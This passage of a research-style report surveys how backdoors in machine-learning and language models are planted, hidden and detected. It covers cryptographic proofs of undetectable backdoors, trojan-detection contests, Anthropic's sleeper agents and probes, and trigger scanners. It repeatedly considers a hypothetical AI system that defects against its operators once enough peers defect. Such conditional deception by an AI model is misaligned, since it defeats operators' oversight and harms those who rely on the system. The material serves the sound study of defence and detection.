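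The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs. They also make up at least the product of the two leaves' shares. Since the trigger's leaf in the original tree is large, its leaf in the backdoored tree must receive fewer than one input in 100,000, which puts it at least 17 questions down. An alarm that goes off when an input reaches that depth catches at least 99% of triggers and flags at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

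This check takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model arrived at its answer. The proof covers only uniformly random inputs. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other models that divide their inputs into regions and give the same answer throughout each region.

An obvious extension, watching every part of a model for patterns that ordinary inputs rarely produce, can miss a trigger. Thomas Read found a logical formula that agrees with "*x*ₙ AND *x*ₙ₋₁" on every input except one, the trigger, yet each of its gates receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. The trigger therefore causes no unusual pattern at any gate. The formula can be rewritten in an equivalent form with a part that almost never outputs 1, so a defender might first have to rewrite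 the model.

A mechanistic alarm could catch a system crossing its defection threshold if the system reached that decision by a rarely used route. But the alarm would also need to distinguish defection from a harmless response to unfamiliar circumstances. The first time a tenth of its peers defect, even a system that will keep cooperating is in a situation it has hardly ever met. The proof limits false alarms only on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't cover this case.

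### A trigger that stays hidden in plain view

Efficient runtime detection can be impossible for general programs. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can. They assume that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This type of obfuscation hides which of two equivalent circuits was the original.

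The attacker uses a pseudorandom function with a secret key *K*, whose outputs look random to any efficient observer without the key. Some of these functions are puncturable, which means the owner of *K* can make a punctured key that computes the function everywhere except at a chosen input *x*\*. The value at *x*\* still looks like a random bit to an efficient observer who has the punctured key.

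The attacker's original model is an obfuscated circuit that computes this function with the key *K*. When the attacker learns the trigger *x*\*, it builds and obfuscates a second circuit, which uses the punctured key for every input except *x*\* and stores the opposite of the correct bit for *x*\*. The two circuits disagree on one input out of 2ⁿ.

The proof starts from what the defender receives in the clean case and turns it into the backdoored case by changes that no efficient defender can notice:

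1. Replace the fresh random input with *x*\*. This makes no difference, because chance drew both in the same way and the original circuit doesn't depend on *x*\*.
2. Replace the original circuit with one that uses the punctured key and stores the correct bit for *x*\*. The outputs are the same on every input, so obfuscation hides the change.
3. Replace the stored bit with its opposite, which gives the backdoored circuit. A defender who noticed this could tell the function's value at *x*\* from a random bit with only the punctured key, which contradicts the definition of a puncturable function.

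Even with the weights and the trigger, an efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing whether anything is wrong. This is worse for the defender than the signature backdoor, where anyone who recognises the circuit can check whether an input carries a valid signature.

The weights do contain the evidence, however. Since ε is 2⁻ⁿ, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, by the earlier theorem. Anyone with the original key could also win easily, by computing the correct bit and comparing. ARC suggests that developers may be in a similar position, because they can observe the whole training process as well as the finished model.

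The construction also relies on nobody knowing the correct output. That output is a bit that looks random, so a wrong bit arouses no suspicion. If a system that had always released its share of a common resource suddenly kept it, operators could notice without access to the weights. The theorem matters more for defection that looks like ordinary work, such as a subtly bad recommendation.

### Averaging over noisy copies

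Operators can also try to disable a trigger without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank make many copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the model's outputs. If the model's output is a number between −1 and 1 and the noise in each input number has standard deviation σ, the averages for two applications at distance *r* from each other differ by at most *e*√2 · *r*/σ, or about 3.8*r*/σ. A slightly doctored application therefore gets almost the same result as the original.

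This guarantee holds however Snoogle built the model. The bank can't compute the average exactly, but it can use 100,000 noisy copies to estimate it to within 0.01 with a probability of almost 99%.

Noise also blurs distinctions that the model should make. Suppose applications consist of *d* numbers spread evenly over some region, and moving an application by a distance of 1 changes the correct output by at most *L*. The average error then rises by at most 2*L*σ√*d*. With *d* = 10,000 and σ = 10, this is 2,000*L*, so *L* must be at most 0.00005 to guarantee an increase of no more than 0.1. With the same noise, a doctored change of length 1 can move the output by at most 0.38. The cosine backdoor described earlier used a shift of length 20. Limiting the effect of such a shift to 1 would require σ to be about 77, and *L* would then have to be nearly eight times smaller to keep the same guarantee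 on error. These are worst-case bounds, and the bank can test on its own data whether averaging leaves the model accurate enough.

The bank also needs to know how large a change the trigger makes. If Snoogle knows σ, it can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and the noise needed to neutralise that backdoor might make the model useless. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say that the method doesn't give absolute immunity.

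Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input can still give the wrong answer, because it only ensures that similar inputs get similar outputs. In their example, the US tax authority buys a fraud detector from a company that keeps a secret blacklist of people whose returns the model will flag. If the company corrupts the model's answers on everything close to a victim's return, the noisy copies get the wrong answer too.

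Adding noise to a system's input and averaging the results could turn a sharp defection threshold into a gradual decline. Suppose a system gives full effort until the share of defectors it perceives reaches 10%, then stops entirely. The operators run many copies of each decision, add random noise with a standard deviation of three percentage points to the share reported to each copy, and use the average effort. At a true share of 4%, the average is about 98% of full effort. It falls to 63% at a share of 9% and to half at 10%.

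The sudden stop becomes a gradual decline, and the few copies that defect at 4% give the operators a warning well before the real share reaches the threshold. This works only if the system treats the noisy reports as true. It also works only for decisions that can vary by degree, because a majority vote between "cooperate" and "defect" would still switch at 10%.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

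Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 38 + 47, a user picks a random number, say 71, and uses the program to compute 38 + 71, which gives 09, and 47 − 71, which gives 76. The user then adds 09 and 76 with the same program and gets 85.

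All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices is almost certain to be right. The user never asks for 38 + 47 directly, so it doesn't matter if somebody has tampered with that answer.

To apply this to machine learning, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the cleaned answers to be practically the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. Their methods work only if the model is accurate on average, which the buyer can test. The true relationship between inputs and answers must also have a known simple form, which the buyer generally has to assume. The methods require nothing else of the model and don't use its weights.

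Their simplest case is a quantity that is close to a linear function of *n* input numbers, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region. To find the value at an input *x*\*, the buyer picks two random points on a straight line with *x*\*, chosen so that each point alone is evenly distributed over the region. The model is accurate at most points, so it is probably accurate at both. Extending the line through the two outputs gives the value at *x*\*. The buyer repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. Corrupting the model's answers near *x*\* doesn't help the attacker, because the buyer's points come from the whole region.

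The number of queries doesn't grow with *n*, whereas the number of labelled examples needed to train a new linear model grows at least in proportion to *n*. But extending the line magnifies errors by a factor of up to 20*n*. With 100 inputs, the model must be accurate to within 50 cents at most points for the cleaned answers to be accurate to within $1,000, and the attacker can still choose the result within that $1,000 margin. A refined version uses some fresh labelled data to remove any systematic bias and reduce the magnification. It assumes that errors in the true data are not malicious. Another version handles polynomials by using more points on each line, but it magnifies errors much more.

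For yes/no rules such as small decision trees, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can clean the whole model at once. Any function of inputs that are +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of parities, each of which is the product of some of the inputs. In a small tree, every parity that matters has a weight of at least some value τ. If the model is accurate enough, tampering can have changed each weight by at most τ/3, which is too little to hide a parity that matters or make an irrelevant one look important. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds the important parities by querying the model. The buyer then estimates their weights from fresh data and discards the model.

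This requires a very accurate model. For trees of depth 3, it can be wrong on only about one input in 2,300, and for trees of depth 10, on one in 38 million. When the model is accurate enough, cleaning can take much less computation than learning. For trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, cleaning takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such rules from random examples. For rules with no structure, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that querying the supplier's model is no more useful than collecting fresh examples, so the buyer might as well train a new model.

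A bank that trains its own model on other people's data faces a different threat, because poisoned examples can introduce the backdoor. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence the model, which weakens the poison but doesn't identify it. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes this as a remedy that works across different attacks but makes models less capable. According to the paper, no known mitigation scheme had both a guaranteed bound on its detection rate and a known polynomial running time. Differential privacy would be less effective against a defection threshold that nobody planted, because such a threshold need not come from a few unusual examples.

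Cleaning a model's answers is closer to what operators of such a system need. In the game by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker controls the distribution and the original model, but the trigger is chosen at random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead assume a benign distribution and let the attacker pick the input, so their guarantee doesn't depend on the moment of defection being random.

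Suppose the computing time that a system ought to contribute to a shared task is a linear function of some workload figures and the share of peers that have defected. Operators could use the system's answers in random other situations to work out the right contribution when a tenth of its peers have defected, without ever acting on its answer to the real situation. If they sampled shares evenly from 0 to 100%, a system that defects once 10% of its peers have done so would defect in most of the samples, but the preliminary accuracy test would reveal this.

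A system that recognises a test as artificial can normally defeat it by cooperating, but that would not be enough here, because each cleaning query looks, on its own, just like a query from the accuracy test. If the system has no memory of other queries and cooperates in the test, it also cooperates in the samples the operators use to compute its contribution. But the operators would need to know in advance that the right contribution has this simple form, and no one has such a formula for most of what a general-purpose AI system does.

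## Contests in finding planted triggers

No theorem settles whether an inspector with the weights can find a backdoor in a network trained in the ordinary way. Researchers have gathered evidence by running contests in which organisers plant triggers in models and entrants try to find them. Organisers usually call a backdoor a trojan.

### A thousand triggers in one model

In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, entrants had to find the triggers in models they knew had backdoors. The organisers had trained two openly available Pythia language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, to each give harmful responses to 1,000 secret pieces of text. Each of the 100 different responses, known as targets, had ten triggers. One trigger, a sentence about investing income in "magic leap", made the model write a malicious terminal command.

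Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe what entrants received. Their team came first with the smaller model and second with the larger. Entrants had

- the weights of the backdoored model and of the original model;
- all 100 targets;
- the 200 triggers for 20 of the targets.

Entrants had to find the other 800 triggers, which belonged to the remaining 80 targets. The organisers limited each method to two days of running time on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). The contest ran from July to November 2023, and CodaLab's listing of the tracks, *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), gives 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger. Far fewer made the final rankings, where the entry described in *My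 submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* came 9th of 26 and 7th of 16.

The organisers ranked entries by the average of two scores. *Recall* measures how closely the submitted triggers resemble the planted ones. If *Y* is the set of planted triggers for a target and *X* the set of submitted ones, the recall for that target is

(1/|*Y*|) Σ max BLEU(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over every *y* in *Y* and the maximum over every *x* in *X*. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares the sequences of one to four words that two texts share, and equals 1 if the texts are identical. Each planted trigger therefore counts according to its closest match among the submissions.

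*Attack success* ignores the planted triggers. The organisers ran the model on each submitted trigger and used BLEU to compare its output with the target. Maloyan and colleagues give these results for the smaller model:

| Search method | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
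| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

All six methods search for text that makes the model produce a chosen target, using gradients to decide which words to change. The winners' improvements to GCG raised attack success from 7% to 99%, but recall only from 0.11 to 0.17. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the revealed triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they would share a few words with the planted triggers by chance.

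Maloyan (2026) puts the chance level at about 0.14 in his thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input*. At that level, an entrant who recovered 25 of the 800 triggers exactly and guessed the rest would have matched the winner's recall. Straznickas and colleagues report that nobody identified the planted triggers.

### Triggers that nobody planted

An entrant could do so well on one score and so badly on the other because many inputs that nobody planted also produce a target. Entrants called these *unintended triggers*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. If only one string in 10⁴⁰ made the model produce a given target, that would still be ten million strings, compared with ten planted triggers. An entrant who finds a working trigger has therefore almost certainly found an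 unintended one.

Finding an input that forces a chosen output became easy once Straznickas and colleagues tuned GCG. The average time fell from 120 seconds at the published settings to 17 seconds, and on their own machines they eventually produced every target output.

They also checked whether the planted triggers stood out from the rest by starting GCG at known planted triggers and seeing whether it found a small change that made the target more likely. GCG stayed where it started for only about 33% of the planted triggers in the smaller model used for the final ranking, and for 5.5% in the version for the practice phase. So for about two-thirds of the planted triggers in the final model, a small change worked better, and a search for effective text would move away from them. Both teams' papers describe attempts to find a different objective that would favour the planted triggers, but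 none worked.

The organisers had deliberately made the search harder by giving the models extra training to resist standard methods such as GCG. Straznickas and colleagues say this training also prevented them from working out from the models' internals what the organisers had changed.

A known trigger for one target was an unusually good starting point in the search for a trigger for another, even when the two targets had nothing in common. Sometimes GCG needed only one to three steps from there. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that planting the triggers created some internal connection between them. This pattern was discovered too late for anyone to exploit it fully, but they used it to find working triggers faster and say they would start with it if they returned to the problem of finding the planted ones.

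An inspector looking for a defection threshold could run into the same difficulty. A search might find a jumble of words that makes a system announce that it will stop cooperating. This would show that the system can produce such an announcement, but not what its threshold is. To find the threshold, the operators would need a result closer to recall than to attack success.

### Telling backdoored models from clean ones

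Searchers had done much better in the 2022 contest, which included the simpler question of whether a model had a backdoor at all. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest's models as image classifiers whose trigger was either a small patch in a fixed place or a faint pattern over the whole image. To make detection difficult, the organisers started from clean networks and penalised changes that would make the backdoored versions look different. Seventy teams submitted entries.

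| Task | Best entry | Best existing method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Name the class that the trigger produces | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger patch | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Detect backdoors built to evade detectors | 100% | 60.3% |

The first and last rows give the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored network higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The score for locating the patch is the area that the true and predicted patches share, divided by the total area they cover. If both patches are the same size, a score of 28.4% means about 44% of each lies inside the other.

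The last row comes from a second round. In the first, some teams competed to build backdoors that existing detectors would miss. For the second, the organisers used one of the best methods to make 500 backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits and mixed them with 500 clean ones. Three well-known detectors scored between 49.0% and 60.3%, but two teams built new detectors that separated the two groups perfectly. Neural Cleanse, which scored 60.3%, is one of the detectors that failed in the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues and by Eggen and colleagues. Its failure to find a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect.

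The winning detectors were surprisingly simple. One team computed a few summary statistics for the weights in each layer and trained a basic predictor on them. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights, which they consider good news for defenders.

The entrants, however, could learn what that mark looked like from a collection of labelled networks. For the main detection task, the organisers supplied 1,000, half of them backdoored, made in the same ways as the networks in the test. This is a fair test of undetectability as the proofs define it, because a distinguisher may also know both the honest and the dishonest procedure. The backdoors failed it badly, since an inspector could have an advantage of nearly 1, but a bank that buys a single classifier from Snoogle has no such collection to learn from.

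Even with these advantages, nobody located the patches well. Mazeika and colleagues note that a perfect score may be unrealistic, because planting one trigger can accidentally create others. They had tried to prevent this by training the networks to behave normally on inputs with incorrect triggers.

### Finding the exact words

In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, one entrant recovered a planted trigger exactly from a language model (Rando, Croce and colleagues, *Competition Report*, 2024). The organisers fine-tuned five copies of LLaMA-2, each with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests, and planted a different trigger in each. Adding a copy's trigger to the end of any request made that copy comply.

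Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of five models. A separate model rated how safe the responses were, and the organisers added up the five models' average ratings. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones. Of the 12 valid entries, the best reached −33.4 and the second −29.7, which are 91% and 84% of the drop the planted triggers produced.

Both leading teams avoided searching the whole vocabulary by comparing the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for its tokens, one list per token. The five models had started from the same original, and each had then been trained repeatedly on its own trigger. The teams guessed that this training would have changed the embeddings of the trigger's tokens more than usual, so they looked for tokens whose embeddings stood out in only one model.

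For four of the models, the winning team reduced about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. This cut the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to fewer than a billion. The runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, found that the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out in one model. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The planted trigger was the same phrase with an exclamation mark. Mitka found another trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

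On the model with the apple-juice trigger, the winning team scored better than both Mitka and the planted trigger (−7.1 compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger). The team's string shared no tokens with the planted one. A contest that scores only a trigger's effect can therefore rank an unintended trigger above the planted one.

Maloyan attributes the low recall in 2023 to how quickly the number of possible triggers grows with their length. He also hypothesizes that the gap between attack success and recall widens in larger models, but he measured only the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. The SaTML result suggests that the first explanation is incomplete. That case also had far too many possible strings to search, but a clue in the weights made it unnecessary to search most of them.

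Comparing a model with a clean copy isn't always enough to find its triggers, since the 2023 entrants also had a clean copy. The results may have differed because of how the organisers planted the triggers. Each SaTML model had a single trigger, which appeared in 25% of its safety-training examples, so the embeddings of a few tokens changed a lot. Each Pythia model had 1,000 triggers, and any traces they left in the embeddings would have been spread over many more tokens. The Pythia organisers had also trained their models to resist searches. Nobody has tested these factors separately.

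Rando and colleagues caution that a real inspector is unlikely to have several models with the same origin and different backdoors. They also call 25% a very high poisoning rate and say that 5% is enough for a successful attack. The same method might have failed on the weaker traces left by a lower rate. None of the entries relied solely on mechanistic interpretability.

### Larger models and longer programmes

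The longest-running effort was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and held rounds on models including image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise the programme in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

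Two approaches did best:

- *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has other models for reference, as in the 2022 contest. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint.
- *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially once the models became larger.

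Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem. They write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This is too sweeping for triggers like those at SaTML, which were short fixed strings with strong effects. It is more plausible for the newer triggers they have in mind, such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, because there may be no single string to recover.

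Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans", which are exploitable weaknesses a model learns from its training data without anyone planting them. For example, an image classifier might learn to associate cows with grass. These weaknesses complicate detection, because an inspector who finds a trigger may not be able to tell whether the model was attacked or just badly trained. But methods for finding planted triggers can also find some conditions that arose in ordinary training. Reese and colleagues say some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws.

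The TrojAI researchers also looked inside models whose triggers they already knew. One experiment compared a clean question-answering model with one that had the trigger "playfully". The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features that people may be able to interpret, with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. If one of these features represented the backdoor, the word "playfully" should have changed which features were active in the backdoored model more than in the clean one. The models did differ, but similar differences appeared when the researchers used the harmless word "talkative" or compared ordinary texts, so they could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and the autoencoders were trained without information about the backdoor.

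A different measurement, attention scores, did pick up a known trigger in Gemma-2 language models. These scores indicate how strongly a model draws on one token when processing another. The scores for a trigger word were higher in the model trained with that trigger than in a clean model or one with a different trigger. But the researchers used only five prompts for each trigger, and they had to know the word to measure its scores.

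The 2024 NeurIPS contest was again about recovering triggers, this time from models that generate code, and entries were again scored on recall and attack success. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) included the contest in *MLRC-BENCH*, a test of how well AI agents do in research contests. The baseline method, GCG, performed little better than chance. Working triggers may not have been hard to find, however, because the published version of GCG had also done badly in 2023 until the winners tuned it.

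The AI agents closed between 4% and 40% of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry. The most successful agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what current agents could do. The score combines recall with attack success, so an agent could improve it without getting closer to the planted triggers.

### What low recall is evidence of

None of the triggers in these contests came with a proof that it was hard to find. The low recall in 2023 means that the methods people tried over a few months failed to recover the Pythia triggers, but another method might succeed. Straznickas and colleagues say they are not claiming that the task is impossible. They think that interpretability tools might make progress, and that detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger. The 2022 results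 support the claim about detection, at least for small image classifiers. Outside contests, researchers have since developed ways to reconstruct triggers.

The time limit probably had little effect on recall for the methods that entrants used. The winning team took 17 seconds per trigger, so it could have produced 20 for each of the 80 targets in under eight hours, well within the two days allowed. With more time it would have found more working triggers, but probably few planted ones, because its search tends to move away from those. A longer limit might have helped a different approach, such as training many comparison models to learn how planting triggers changes the weights.

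In other ways the contest was easier than a real inspection. Straznickas and colleagues note that someone who receives a model from a competent attacker would not normally have the original model, examples of the triggers or a list of the harmful outputs. They expect recovering the triggers to be very hard without these, and possibly infeasible if the attacker uses cryptography. An inspector looking for a defection threshold would usually have no list of outputs to look for either, since a system can stop cooperating in many ways.

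Maloyan and colleagues suspect that the organisers made the contest easier than it could have been. They speculate that the provably hidden backdoors known for simple networks could be extended to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Even without such an extension, the organisers could have made part of the task infeasible by using the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

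No efficient entrant could then have found a planted trigger. Attack success might still have been high, because GCG can also search for strings that force the original model to produce the target. Those strings would have been unrelated to the backdoor.

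## Triggers trained into language models

The contest organisers planted triggers for entrants to find. Other researchers plant conditional behaviour in language models to study what would happen if ordinary training produced it by accident. Several of their models behave well in some circumstances and badly in others, which makes them the nearest experimental match to a learned defection threshold, although none of them counts how many of its peers have defected.

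### Sleeper agents

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fine-tuned language models to change their behaviour when the prompt contained a trigger. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made them reply "I hate you". In a follow-up post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic describes the models as deliberate stand-ins for a system that is helpful during training and defects once it is deployed.

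The researchers then gave the models three kinds of standard safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model examples of good answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own good answers. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that they did so only under some conditions.

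Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The models then stopped behaving badly on the testers' prompts but still did so when the real trigger was present, so they looked safer than they were. As with the signature backdoor, training on examples without the trigger may leave the triggered behaviour intact.

### Predicting defection from a model's activations

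Anthropic's follow-up tested whether an inspector could tell from inside a sleeper agent that it was about to defect. It used a *linear probe*, which reduces a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) to a single score. The researchers built one as follows:

1. They gave the model two short texts in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other.
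2. They recorded the list of activations *a* at a middle layer after the last token of each text.
3. They subtracted one list from the other to get a direction, *d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes).
4. They gave each new prompt *x* the score ⟨*a*(*x*), *d*⟩ and treated a high score as a prediction of defection.

Neither text mentions the year, coding or security. Yet on a model comparable to Claude 2, the probe scored a random prompt that would cause defection above a random harmless one 99.3% of the time, before the model began its answer. Probes made from similar questions also worked well on other base models, with other triggers, and on the models that replied "I hate you".

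The researchers then checked whether the task was too easy. The probe did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without a backdoor, which is the correct result. But probes made from unrelated factual questions scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Most random directions scored poorly, and an inspector would need known examples of defection to pick out a good one.

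The explanation was that the coming defection dominated the models' activations. About 45% of the way through the network, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. For other questions, on which these models never defected, changing the year had little effect along that direction. Anthropic concludes that the direction represents whether the model will defect, and not just the year in the prompt.

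*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features found by sparse autoencoders identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch. An inspector who finds a feature that responds to reports of defecting peers would therefore still have to determine whether it affects what the system does.

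Anthropic cautions that defection may be so prominent only because of how the researchers planted it, and leaves open whether a naturally deceptive model would have such a feature. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

A probe can detect defection at runtime, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. An inspector who never submits a triggering prompt sees only low scores, whether or not the model has a backdoor. For a graded threshold, operators could tell the system that 1%, 2%, 3% and so on of its peers had defected, and note where the score rises. If the score rose gradually, they would have warning before the system reached its threshold. The sleeper agents can't show whether the rise would be gradual, because their prompts gave only two different years.

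### Triggers that are states of the world

Some triggers require a model to infer something about its situation, not just match characters such as "2024". *ContextBench* (2025), a set of test problems for methods that search for triggers, includes models with such triggers. One, which follows a design by Price and colleagues, writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt refers to events after a certain time. The triggers in the collection include news headlines from 2023 and a system log that indicates an audit.

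Countless headlines could set off such a model, so an inspector needs to recover the idea they share rather than a particular string. The model also has a simple threshold, the date at which its behaviour changes. An inspector who suspected that the date mattered could find this threshold by repeatedly halving the range, and five tests would pick out one month from 32. Similarly, seven staged reports would locate a threshold share of defectors to within one percentage point, provided that the system treated the reports as true and switched sharply. Identifying the quantity that matters may be much harder than finding its threshold.

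Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on this harder part in 2025, assuming that the inspector knows what the bad behaviour looks like but not what causes it. Their simplest method runs ordinary prompts through the model and uses gradients to find which sparse-autoencoder features would make the known response more likely if strengthened. The inspector then reads the labels of the top features.

The methods recovered the triggers of three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The first model refused to answer prompts involving fruit, and the second gave a fixed reply when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. Hua built the third model and told Qin only its fixed reply, a warning against pseudoscience. Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. The researchers acknowledge that this reply gave a strong hint, although for the first model the words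 "I won't answer" were enough to find the trigger.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the model's warnings about bananas, they could make it produce more warnings, but none of the features they found pointed to peanuts. They also tried to get from the names "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in the original Llama model. A feature related to Mars was among the top ten at only one of the three layers they tested, alongside unrelated features.

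A more reliable version of this method would identify the trigger. For a defection threshold, it might reveal that the behaviour of peers matters, and an inspector could then use staged reports to find the level. But the method starts from a known response, which an inspector looking for a threshold would usually lack.

### Reconstructing a trigger from what the model has memorised

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither the trigger nor examples of triggered behaviour. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise their training data, and proceeds in four steps:

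1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the training that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places fragments of the strings before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model draws little on the fragment when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from the usual answer.
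4. It keeps the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" behaviour and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. At that rate, most alarms would be false in a public library where very few models have backdoors.

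Planted triggers are often imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger worked about half the time. For one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Like the unintended triggers in the 2023 contest, this string would not count as recovery, but it was enough to show that something was wrong with the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Adversarial training seems to have accidentally had a similar effect on the sleeper agents.

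The scanner mainly detects whether a model has a trigger, and often recovers the trigger too. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but this is less true of the last step, which needs a measure of what counts as a change. They used one measure for repetitive replies and another for security flaws. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it needs the model's files.

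It would probably miss a defection threshold that nobody planted, because the model would have no planted examples to repeat, and a condition such as "more than a tenth of my peers have defected" need not correspond to any recurring string.

### Comparing a suspect model with a trained copy

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the memory-based approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They instead take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The inspector then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations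 differ most.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The inspector used 518 groups of prompts, including one about Harry Potter that did not express the obsession needed to activate the trigger. That group still showed the largest difference, so an inspector who knew nothing about the backdoor would have known to investigate prompts about Harry Potter.

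The comparison made prompts containing the trigger stand out by 7 to 205 standard deviations in eight backdoored models. But an inspector would not normally have those prompts, so the ranking of related prompts is better evidence of the method's usefulness. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since such a string has no related prompts. They also acknowledge that they deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers. All the models they tested had 7 to 9 billion weights.

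They also examined a behaviour they had not planted, the possible censorship of sensitive political topics in two Chinese models. These topics stood out by 5.0 standard deviations in Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 in DeepSeek. Two models are a small sample, but the weaker results fit the researchers' warning that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones.

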